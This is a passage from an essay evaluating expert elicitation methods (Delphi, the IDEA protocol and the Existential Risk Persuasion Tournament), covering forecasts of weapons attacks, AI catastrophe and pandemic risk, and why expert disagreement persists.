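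The same result can be read more favourably. Everyone saw a majority that disagreed with them, so people who had started out right saw a wrong majority, and people who had started out wrong saw a right one. If people had simply moved towards the majority, right and wrong answers would have flipped at the same rate. On most questions, though, more people had started out right, so more answers would have got worse than better. If 65 answers in 100 were right at first and a tenth of all answers flipped regardless of merit, 6.5 would get worse and only 3.5 would get better. For the two numbers to balance, wrong answers must have flipped nearly twice as often as right ones. The 65 is only an illustration (on nine of the ten questions, between 50% and 80% started out right), but the difference suggests that the reasons helped somewhat, or that people who were wrong vaguely sensed it.

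In a real Delphi the majority isn't rigged. In this experiment it was initially right on eight of the ten questions, and even blindly following a majority like that makes individuals more accurate. But a panel can't know in advance whether the majority is right on its question. The experiment's yes-or-no format also ruled out small adjustments. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions tend to change much more in real Delphis, which mostly use finer scales.

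Fish and colleagues (2020) asked participants in three real Delphi surveys why they had changed their scores, and sorted 2,298 reasons into categories. The most common was having had time to reflect (23%). The second was what the researchers call vicarious thinking (21%), and participants attributed about two-thirds of that to seeing others' scores. More items reached consensus in the second round than in the first. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and few would admit to wanting to fit in. But if time to reflect is the largest single cause of revision, some of the benefit of a Delphi would come from asking everyone to answer twice, without feedback.

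### Delphi against averages and meetings

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) is still the most useful tally of controlled studies. It counted how often Delphi panels beat two simpler methods. Delphi beat "statistical groups", where a researcher averages separate estimates with no feedback, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

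If Delphi were no better than a plain average, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. The 5 to 1 split against ordinary meetings is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, and a study in which Delphi did no better than an average may have been harder to publish. Still, the comparison with averages is the important one, because the earlier algebra showed that individual estimates can improve just by moving towards the middle. A Delphi panel that beats the average of its members' separate answers must have gained from more than this movement.

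Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. Perhaps the benefit comes from features these procedures share, such as making people write down an answer and then reconsider it.

The studies are also small. Bolger and colleagues calculate that a proper comparison of five-member and nine-member panels would take 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. They know of only two earlier studies of panel size. One had at most seven panels per condition and found that larger panels were slightly less accurate but more confident. The other ran a five-round Delphi with a single panel of each size, and the best size varied with the type of problem and the round.

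It is therefore unclear how many rounds are worth running. Bolger and colleagues list the number of rounds among the choices that laboratory evidence doesn't yet support. The common rule is to run rounds until the answers stop changing, but this guarantees only stability. Suppose everyone moves 30% of the way to the average each time. After one, two and three rounds of feedback, the spread falls to 70%, 49% and 34% of its original size, while the average stays the same. Answers can keep converging for as long as the organiser keeps asking, but people probably get most of what they can learn from each other's reasons the first time they read them. A second round therefore has a clear purpose, but a third or fourth needs new arguments or evidence to justify it.

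### Weapons of mass destruction, with one round and with two

These experiments mostly used questions whose answers could soon be checked. Security experts have used both a single survey and a Delphi on a problem more like AI catastrophe, where the event is rare or unprecedented and there are few records.

Richard Lugar, a US senator who had spent years working to secure Soviet weapons, conducted the single survey. In 2004 and 2005 his staff approached 132 experts on weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied, some after Lugar called them himself. Booker, Baxter and Scouras revisited the results in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

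| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The experts' ten-year answers ranged from 0% to 100% for every kind of attack, including nuclear. The type of attack and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Booker and colleagues couldn't say what explained the rest, because the survey had not recorded how the experts reasoned.

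Some of the spread was probably artificial. On the ten-year nuclear question, 16% of the answers lay between 50% and 59%, and only about 1% in each of the neighbouring bands. Booker and colleagues infer that many people had chosen exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant even odds, but people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Leaving out that whole group would lower the average from about 29% to about 25%. A second round in which people explained their answers might have separated the two meanings, but the survey had only one.

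None of the four kinds of attack had occurred by the time Booker and colleagues wrote. They judge the experts' predictive ability to have been poor, but the absence of attacks is fairly weak evidence for this. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the experts' ten-year averages implied about a 20% chance of a decade without any of them. For a forecaster who gave each kind a 5% chance, the figure would have been 81%, so a decade without attacks favours that forecaster over the experts by only about four to one. When Booker and colleagues updated the ten-year nuclear average on the absence of attacks, as an illustration, it fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

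A longer period provides stronger evidence. At the experts' five-year rates, the chance of three five-year periods passing without any of the four attacks would be about 6%. But the experts didn't forecast that far ahead, and the chance would be higher if the risks were correlated. They most likely overestimated the danger, but it is still unclear by how much.

The people who answered were also unlikely to understate the danger. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons, and 79% of respondents thought their own country spent too little on preventing it, while none thought it spent too much. Lugar warned that his study was not a scientific poll, but most documents that cite it omit this warning. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) collected examples, including an Alaskan news site's report that "the world faces a 29 percent chance there will be a nuclear attack".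 The 29% figure leaves out the lower median and the range of answers, which ran from 0% to 100%.

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) put similar questions to a Delphi panel ten years after Lugar. The American government had halted funding for experiments that give influenza viruses new abilities, pending an analysis of the risks and benefits. Boddie and colleagues argued that judging the security risk of such research required first estimating how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security. Fifty-nine American experts from fields such as biodefence, public health, veterinary medicine and counterterrorism answered over two rounds.

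The second round did not produce agreement. Boddie (2015), in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, told a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva that there was "large disagreement" about the threat. One question was about the likelihood of a large-scale attack within ten years, and Lugar had asked about a major biological attack over the same period. The second round may have narrowed the spread of answers, since a wide final spread doesn't show whether the first was wider still. But the remaining dispute was similar to the one in Lugar's survey.

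The panel agreed more on comparisons than on probabilities. It rated the use of biological weapons by states as significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state groups (p < 0.001). People can agree on a ranking while differing widely over how likely any attack is. Rankings also depend on what the organisers ask people to compare. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) reports another Delphi, in which the experts tended to worry most about naturally occurring pathogens, then about accidental releases of natural pathogens, and then about deliberate ones.

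In the Boddie study, 51 of the 59 experts (86%) said there was a "red line" that research into biological threats should not cross. That is enough to count as consensus under any threshold that Delphi studies commonly use, but few of the 51 said where the line was. The agreement had little substance, since people can agree on a phrase when each gives it their own meaning. A later paper on the same panel, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017), called for further discussion of what the red line would be.

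### Three rounds on AI risk

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi on AI risk was larger, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks over a five-year horizon, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question about their top concerns. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

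For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would adopt "pragmatic" safety measures. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to the risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it.

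Between rounds, the experts received histograms, each other's comments and a summary of those comments. An AI system wrote at least one of the summaries. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it.

The published comments include both persuasion and resistance. One expert rated the organisations that deploy AI as primarily responsible for polluting the information ecosystem, and said other experts' input had clarified the point. Another stood by a rating while conceding that "It may not be consensus". A third thought the majority was wrong to hold developers primarily responsible for security flaws, because no system can be expected to secure itself. Saeri and colleagues chose these comments partly for their clarity, so we can't tell from them which reaction was more common.

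For vulnerability and responsibility, the main text defines consensus as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. The supplementary material gives 50% instead of 60%, and it's unclear which the researchers applied. By their count, the panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where it rated an actor extremely vulnerable, but in only 14% where it rated one moderately vulnerable. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because two people with very different ideas of how bad "extremely" is will both choose 5, the highest rating.

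Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity because each expert had given a distribution instead of a single rating, and a threshold would have discarded most of that information. Suppose one expert puts 10 points on minor harm, 80 on substantial and 10 on severe, while another puts 20 on each of the five levels. Both have a median of "substantial" and an average severity of 3 out of 5. Under a rule based on the median, they would count as agreeing perfectly, even though the first expert gives catastrophe no chance and the second gives it 20%.

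The panel's typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply over how many points to put on catastrophe. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming things carry on as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
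| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of expert opinion. With about 120 people answering, the width of the interval for dangerous capabilities implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Since no estimate can go below zero, an average of 21.5% with that much spread means that most estimates can't have been close to 21.5%. For example, three-quarters of the panel at 6% and a quarter at 68% would produce both figures. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but an average in the low twenties is compatible with a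 panel that contains one group with low estimates and another with high ones.

Saeri and colleagues attribute the disagreement in the tails to missing base rates. Cybercrime has a record of damage that can be used to estimate future damage. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and extreme concentrations of power have no similar record, and disagreement about them was greater. Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Better evidence could in principle show who is vulnerable to a risk, but whether a cloud provider should be responsible for what its customers' AI does is largely a moral and legal question. They say the Delphi exposed the disagreements about severity without resolving them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better.

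The effect of the three rounds is unknown, because the paper reports final results and none of its fourteen supplementary files is devoted to how ratings changed between rounds. The team has put its data online, so others may be able to work this out. For now, the 21.5% can't be credited to the Delphi procedure, because the average might have been about the same in September. Even a narrower spread in November wouldn't prove that anyone had changed their mind. Fifty-eight people dropped out along the way, and if those who disagreed most with the panel were the most likely to leave, their departure alone would have made it look more united.

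### Who answered, and what counted as catastrophic

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about four in ten, apparently came through a public self-nomination form or outreach in professional networks. All of them had to show at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts are.

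Letting people choose which risks to rate adds another selection effect. Environmental harm had the fewest specialists, 34, and was one of only five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures. Those 34 may know something that others don't, but people who think AI's energy use is a minor problem are also less likely to have become experts on it. The panel for each risk therefore probably leans towards people who take that risk seriously, and feedback between rounds can't correct this because the sceptics aren't on the panel.

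The definition of catastrophe was also broad. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, and an expert could choose the top level based on any one of them. Several countries losing power, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy would each qualify, as would a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Putting a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion equates one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. The financial scale also had a gap, since a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

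Experts could also add up losses in different ways. One expert, writing about false information, treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently because that comes to $100 billion over five years. On that reading, a steady stream of ordinary fraud is a catastrophe even without a single large disaster. Another expert, picturing one terrible event, could have given a much lower number on the same scale while expecting the same future. These comments date from the second and third rounds, so differences of interpretation had survived at least one exchange of views. Delphi seems best suited to resolving such differences, but here it did so only partly.

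Such a broad definition makes the figures hard to compare with other forecasts, as the LEAP example showed. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with a public forecasting platform to within a factor of ten, but the platform question they cite uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The thresholds differ too much for this agreement to be a real check on the panel's accuracy.

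The study's most quotable finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. If the 18 were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high, because the risks are probably correlated. They also describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the scale could push some risks across the 10% line. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's MIT website, heads its first takeaway with the claim that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" that probability and attributes it to experts only in the sentence below, which is much how Lugar's 29% lost its caveats.

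## Discussion between two private estimates: the IDEA record

One expert in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi treated losses of $20 billion a year as a catastrophe, while others may have had a single disaster in mind. A facilitator who spotted the difference could have asked the panel about it and rewritten the scale before anyone answered again. IDEA includes time for this between its two private estimates, and participants never have to agree.

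### What the discussion is for

Protocols for expert judgement differ in how much discussion they allow. In Cooke's classical method, experts answer once and don't see one another's estimates. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, they discuss their first answers and then agree on one probability distribution for the whole group. In IDEA, they also discuss their first answers, but each expert then gives a second estimate privately. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), who reviewed the field in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no well-powered experiment that had compared these protocols. The only test of SHELF's accuracy they could cite involved three experts.

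The argument for discussion is largely that it helps experts clear up ambiguous wording. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that misunderstandings are harder to remove in a Delphi, because the experts can't question one another freely. They cite a Delphi on probability distributions that was considerably delayed, possibly for this reason. Discussion also lets experts share evidence, and the facilitator is supposed to press them for reasons against the view the group favors.

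Discussion reduces anonymity. Someone who defends an estimate at length largely gives away that it is theirs, and someone who wants to stay anonymous may leave a good estimate undefended. The private second round limits the harm, because a person who has lost an argument in front of colleagues can still write down what they believe. The facilitator may also matter a lot, but the 2021 review reports no known studies of how facilitators affect a group.

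### The four-step question

For a quantity such as a starfish count, organisers ask for four numbers in a fixed order. Hanea and Hemming give the wording in their slides, *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, starting with "Realistically, what do you think is the lowest plausible value?" Participants then give the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and their confidence that the interval contains the truth.

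The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they write. Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Intelligence Game* that people who start with a best guess tend to set their range by adding and subtracting about 10%, which makes it too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes them look for reasons the value might be low and, separately, reasons it might be high.

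The organisers then rescale the intervals to a common confidence level. If $l$, $b$ and $u$ are a participant's lowest, best and highest values, $m$ the stated confidence and $j$ the common level, the new bounds are

$$l' = b - (b-l)\,\frac{j}{m}, \qquad u' = b + (u-b)\,\frac{j}{m}.$$

Hemming and colleagues set $j$ at 80% in their reef study. Suppose a participant gives a lower bound of 0.05 starfish per tow, a best estimate of 0.5 and an upper bound of 2, with 50% confidence. The distance from the best estimate to each bound is multiplied by 80/50, or 1.6, so the upper bound becomes 2.9. The lower bound becomes −0.22, which is impossible, so the organisers cut it off at zero. Hanea and Hemming list such physical limits among the method's difficulties, along with very low confidence levels. At 10% confidence, the interval would stretch eightfold.

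The conversion is also only approximate. If a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, stretching a 50% interval by 1.6 produces an interval that should contain the truth about 72% of the time, not 80%. Shrinking a 95% interval by the same method produces one that should contain it about 90% of the time. Hemming and colleagues say that fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the graphs or the discussion. Scores are probably more sensitive, so a hit rate a few points from 80% could come partly from the conversion rather than from overconfidence.

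For an event that will either happen or not, organisers drop the confidence question and ask for the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best estimate. These bounds are hard to interpret when the event is a one-off, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100. An interval for the number of starfish can be checked against a survey count, but an election produces a winner and no true probability to check an interval against. In their 2021 review, Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for the bounds, since this should make people consider both sides, and then using only the best estimate in the analysis. They describe the supposed benefit as a sensible intuition that researchers haven't tested enough.

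### Accuracy on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues scored individuals, small groups and a pool of everyone, both before and after discussion, so their results show roughly where the gains came from. The 14 questions covered seven biological and seven physical measurements, including coral bleaching, the commercial catch of coral trout, river flow and sea temperature. Thirteen could be scored. Five to nine people in each of the eight groups completed both rounds. The errors in the table are ALRE scores, so lower is better, and the hit rate is the share of 80% intervals that contained the true value.

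| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Error, median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error, median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Error, all 58 people pooled | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Hit rate, median group | 69% | 77% |
| Hit rate, all 58 people pooled | 69% | 69% |

Averaging reduced error more than discussion did. Before discussion, the typical group's average had an error 0.011 lower than the typical individual's, and discussion lowered it by only another 0.004. Even after discussion, the typical individual was less accurate than a plain average of a few people who had not talked to each other.

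Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 ended up with a lower error. The typical participant changed only three of the 13 best estimates, and about two-thirds of those changes were improvements. But when a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time (95% interval 44% to 60%), which is hardly better than chance. The groups' error fell anyway, presumably because the improvements were larger than the losses. Six groups improved by a median of 0.003, while two got worse by a median of 0.001.

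Discussion seems to have helped the groups mainly by removing slips, rather than by spreading knowledge. The strongest evidence is the 58-person average, whose error barely changed and whose hit rate didn't change at all. If participants had learned much about the reef from one another, that average should have improved along with those of the groups. Hemming and colleagues attribute the largest improvements to clearing up ambiguity. Correcting a slip helps a small group more because a large pool dilutes the error. The mistaken guess of 60 starfish, for example, would add 7.5 to the average of eight people but only about 1 to the average of 58.

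That is still a useful result, because most real panels are small. The improvement in the hit rate is weaker evidence. There were only 13 questions, so going from 69% to 77% means the median group's intervals contained the truth on ten instead of nine. The groups didn't achieve this by widening their intervals, though, since the typical width stayed the same.

### Four years of geopolitical forecasts

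In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsors research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. The Melbourne researchers joined one team and used IDEA to run their groups. Over the four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions, in groups of about ten. A typical question was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. Most questions resolved within a year.

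Hanea and colleagues found that most participants had better average Brier scores after discussion than before. Participants also became more confident and gave narrower intervals. But among people who had answered at least 20 questions, none of the correlations between confidence and accuracy was significant on a two-sided test. The extra confidence after discussion is therefore poor evidence that people had learned something. Hanea and colleagues suspect that it came from seeing other people's intervals, not from the conversation.

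Wintle and colleagues report that in the first year, among participants who revised their forecasts, Brier scores were 23% better in the second round than in the first. Because Brier scores square each error, this corresponds to errors about 12% smaller. The 23% figure excludes participants who didn't revise. If half of the forecasts had stayed the same and had started out as accurate as the rest, the overall score would have improved by about 11%.

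In that first year, the American groups also beat IARPA's baseline, an unweighted average of analysts' forecasts, by 10%. The Australian groups beat it by 51%, but that figure is hard to interpret because they answered different questions, which the researchers had matched to the official ones by time, structure and context. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) analysed the tournament further in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* and concluded that IDEA performed well against both a simple average and a prediction market. They add that some of the differences were not statistically significant and that the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

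In later years the researchers could see on a website who took part in the discussion. People who commented more, shared more sources and opened more of other people's sources had better Brier scores. This could mean that discussion helps, or that conscientious people both read more and forecast better. A better test would be whether active participants improved more between the two rounds than less active ones with the same first-round accuracy.

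### What discussion costs in independence

Errors cancel in an average only to the extent that people make different ones. Suppose that the errors of $n$ people each have variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

For ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the expected squared error of their average is $0.37\sigma^2$, about the same as for 2.7 independent people. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.4, it would be $0.46\sigma^2$, equivalent to 2.2 independent people. Each person's squared error would then have to fall by about 20% to keep the average as accurate as before.

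These correlations are invented, but the formula helps explain results from both trials. As $n$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so adding people barely reduces it. On the reef, 58 people together did no better than groups of five to nine. In the tournament's first year, Wintle and colleagues found that different groups produced very similar averages, even when those averages were far from the outcome. They suspected that everyone had been reading the same sources, and discussion within a group can't remove an error that all its members share.

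*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* describes the tournament groups' loss of independence after discussion as "relatively modest" and more than worth it for the gain in group accuracy. Hanea and colleagues, writing later about the same analysis, describe dependence before and after discussion as "effectively the same". The measure was the average correlation between members' answers within a group, calculated conditional on the outcomes so that people don't look dependent merely because they all answered correctly.

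This is fairly good evidence against herding. If the members of a ten-person group started with a correlation of 0.5 and each moved 30% of the way to the group's average, the correlation would rise to about 0.68, which should have been visible in the data.

But correlation doesn't measure how far apart people's estimates are. If one person's probabilities are 20 points higher than a colleague's on every question, the two sets of estimates have a correlation of 1. The AI-risk camps disagree largely in this way, with one side consistently higher, so the tournament's correlations don't indicate whether IDEA would narrow the gap.

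The reef study is only slightly more informative about convergence, because Hemming and colleagues concentrated on scoring accuracy. The gap between the typical individual's error and the typical group's error gives a rough indication, since for squared errors it equals the variance of the estimates. The reef study used a different error measure, on which the gap fell from 0.011 to 0.008, so the estimates may have moved modestly closer together. Most of the disagreement must have survived, though, since only one or two members of a group changed their best estimate on any given question. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink, and more of a tendency for people to keep their first answer.

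### The missing control group

Both research teams acknowledge that their trials had no control group that answered twice without discussion. The improvement could therefore have come from the discussion, from seeing the graph of other people's estimates, or from having a second try.

People can improve their estimates considerably by trying again on their own. In the sea-ice experiment by Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, people who worked alone improved more than half as much as people who saw others' answers without political cues. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which averaging two guesses by one person, with no interaction, improved accuracy by 4 percentage points. Their own 23% is hard to compare with that figure because it comes from a different kind of task and only from people who chose to revise.

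News may also have moved the estimates. The first reports of coral bleaching on the Great Barrier Reef appeared near the end of the first round, and by the end of the discussion they were in the media almost daily. Participants typically raised their estimates on the bleaching question, which was also one of the two that the facilitator had reworded. Between the two answers, the wording changed, news coverage grew and colleagues commented, so nobody can now tell which of these moved the estimates. Timing could also have affected the tournament results, because participants made their second forecasts closer to the deadline, when forecasting is generally easier.

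In a better trial, half the groups could receive the reworded questions and answer again after the same ten days, without seeing anyone's estimates or comments. The extra cost would be small, since Hemming and colleagues needed only a conference call, email and PDF forms for the whole reef study. The main difficulty would be finding enough groups, because eight are too few to detect an effect of this size.

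### Participants without sides

People in these trials were uncertain, but there is little sign that they were opposed to each other. Hemming and colleagues recruited from a marine-science conference and their professional networks, and assigned people to groups at random. Wintle and colleagues required only an interest in world affairs. In the tournament's second year they also mixed political ideologies within groups, but a liberal and a conservative needn't disagree about whether the Taliban will begin official talks by April. People can lower an estimate of starfish density more easily than one they have defended in public for ten years.

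Hanea and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their findings hold where participants want status or have reasons to guard information. Both conditions apply to AI risk, where some of the best-informed people work for companies that keep their research secret.

Biosecurity would be a closer comparison, since experts there also judge rare and damaging events. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* lists Australia's biosecurity first among the protocol's uses but gives no accuracy figures for it. Accuracy improved after discussion in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, which included biosecurity specialists, but they were answering test questions with known answers, not forecasting outbreaks. Real biosecurity forecasts are often difficult to score because people act on them. If an agency inspects more cargo after a panel warns about a pest, and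 the pest never arrives, the panel may have been wrong or the inspections may have worked.

### From reef counts to AI catastrophe

Clearer wording is the benefit most likely to carry over to AI risk, because a facilitator can clarify a question without knowing the answer. Suppose one person's estimate of 25% combines a 10% chance of extinction with a 15% chance that people survive but lose control of their future, while an opponent's 0.1% covers only extinction. Asking both about extinction alone would cut the ratio between their estimates from 250 to 100, a large correction that still leaves them far apart. Wording probably explains even less of the gap in the 2023 collaboration, where both sides had worked on the same question together.

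Slips in estimates of AI risk should be equally easy to catch. A participant who means a 10% chance might type 0.1 into a box that expects a percentage, a mistake similar to the 60-starfish one. On a small panel, one such entry could change the average noticeably, but a facilitator who asked about the lowest estimates would probably find it.

The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over. Reef participants could look up the previous year's count, and some of their comments suggested that they had simply extended past data in a straight line. Hemming and colleagues therefore question how well experts would do if conditions departed sharply from the past. No such data exist for AI catastrophe. A participant who misjudged the position of Rib Reef could check it and find the mistake, but nobody can check whether a future AI system will resist being shut down. Researchers have used IDEA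 to estimate harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks by breaking the problem into steps, some of which are closer to the kind of question on which the protocol has been tested.

The bounds in IDEA's questions could be useful even if nobody can score them, because they can help distinguish uncertainty from opposition. Suppose one person's best estimate of the risk is 10%, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%, and another's is 2%, with a range of 0.2% to 15%. Each considers the other's best estimate plausible, so a few new facts might bring them together. Now suppose one person's estimate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 50%, and the other's is 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1%. Their ranges don't overlap. A facilitator can ask both for their reasons, but IDEA doesn't require either to name the evidence that would change their mind.

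## Written argument with prizes, and the effect of later events

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons, whereas Delphi and IDEA groups don't reward participants for changing an opponent's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (some of the institute's summaries swap the two numbers). Participants made forecasts and argued about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and dozens of smaller questions. By the end, neither group had changed the other's views much.

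### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each mixed team could read another team's work. Participants could revise their own forecasts throughout.

Participants argued mostly in writing. They gave reasons for their forecasts, and each team combined these on a shared web page. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the page had to give the best case for the team's median, the case for plausible higher and lower numbers, and the main points of disagreement. A Delphi panellist who sees a histogram and a few comments gets much less than this.

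The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030, and they also offered prizes for good written reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the design was meant to encourage reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about 2100, though, nobody can yet tell whether a persuasive argument made forecasts more or less accurate.

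### The gap at the end

The table shows the final medians for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
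| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The table has no row for climate change because the published risk estimates don't include one for it. The tournament's climate questions covered topics such as global temperature and the cost of clean technology.

Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median gives a rough chance that a catastrophe, once it had happened, would go on to kill nearly everyone. For AI this is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so the two groups almost agreed on that step. They disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe in the first place. For engineered pathogens the same division gives about 1% and 33%, which means that most of that dispute was about the last step. (A ratio of two medians isn't the median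 of individual ratios, so these figures are only a guide.)

The estimates for nuclear war lie in between, at about 2% and 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

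People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This suggests that part of the dispute about AI risk has little to do with AI. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will expect any large shock to be worse, and an argument about how language models work won't change that belief.

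The two groups were closer on how to divide resources among the risks. Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. The one exception was a question in which participants divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no spending on catastrophic risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first on that question and AI second.

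### AI compared with engineered pathogens

The gap on catastrophe was smaller for engineered pathogens than for AI, both in percentage points (2.2 versus 9.9) and as a ratio. The gap on extinction was also smaller for pathogens in percentage points, but far larger as a ratio.

The gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction risk also widened, from roughly tenfold to a hundredfold. Between surveys before and after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate fell by an order of magnitude while the experts' rose slightly. Estimates of the risk of a catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude.

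Argument can't have directly caused this slight rise in the median, because the participants never discussed the question. The organisers feared that written reasons would give someone dangerous ideas, so they kept the question out of the tournament and asked it only in the two surveys. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so the departures could easily account for the rise.

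They are a less likely explanation for the tenfold fall among the superforecasters, 73 of whom answered the second survey. Both groups' estimates of extinction from natural pathogens also fell by an order of magnitude, again without discussion. Four months of work on other unlikely events may have made people more willing to write down very small numbers.

Participants did debate a milder version, about an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their final medians were 4% for superforecasters and 10.25% for biorisk experts, a ratio of 2.6. That is less than half the ratio for an AI catastrophe, but the death threshold is ten times lower, so the comparison doesn't show that debate works better on biology.

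The groups' answers about particular routes to disaster were even more similar. The median expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. The experts also expected fewer biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters, although the experts thought extinction by 2100 was a hundred times more likely. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of the routes. The experts may instead have had a different route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

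### Why so few people moved

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that the tournament produced "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the groups. The institute adds that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that so little movement would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who learns that dozens of careful people put the risk eight times lower should normally move at least a little. Karger and colleagues find it less puzzling if people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely because the outcome could not embarrass them for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future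 but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

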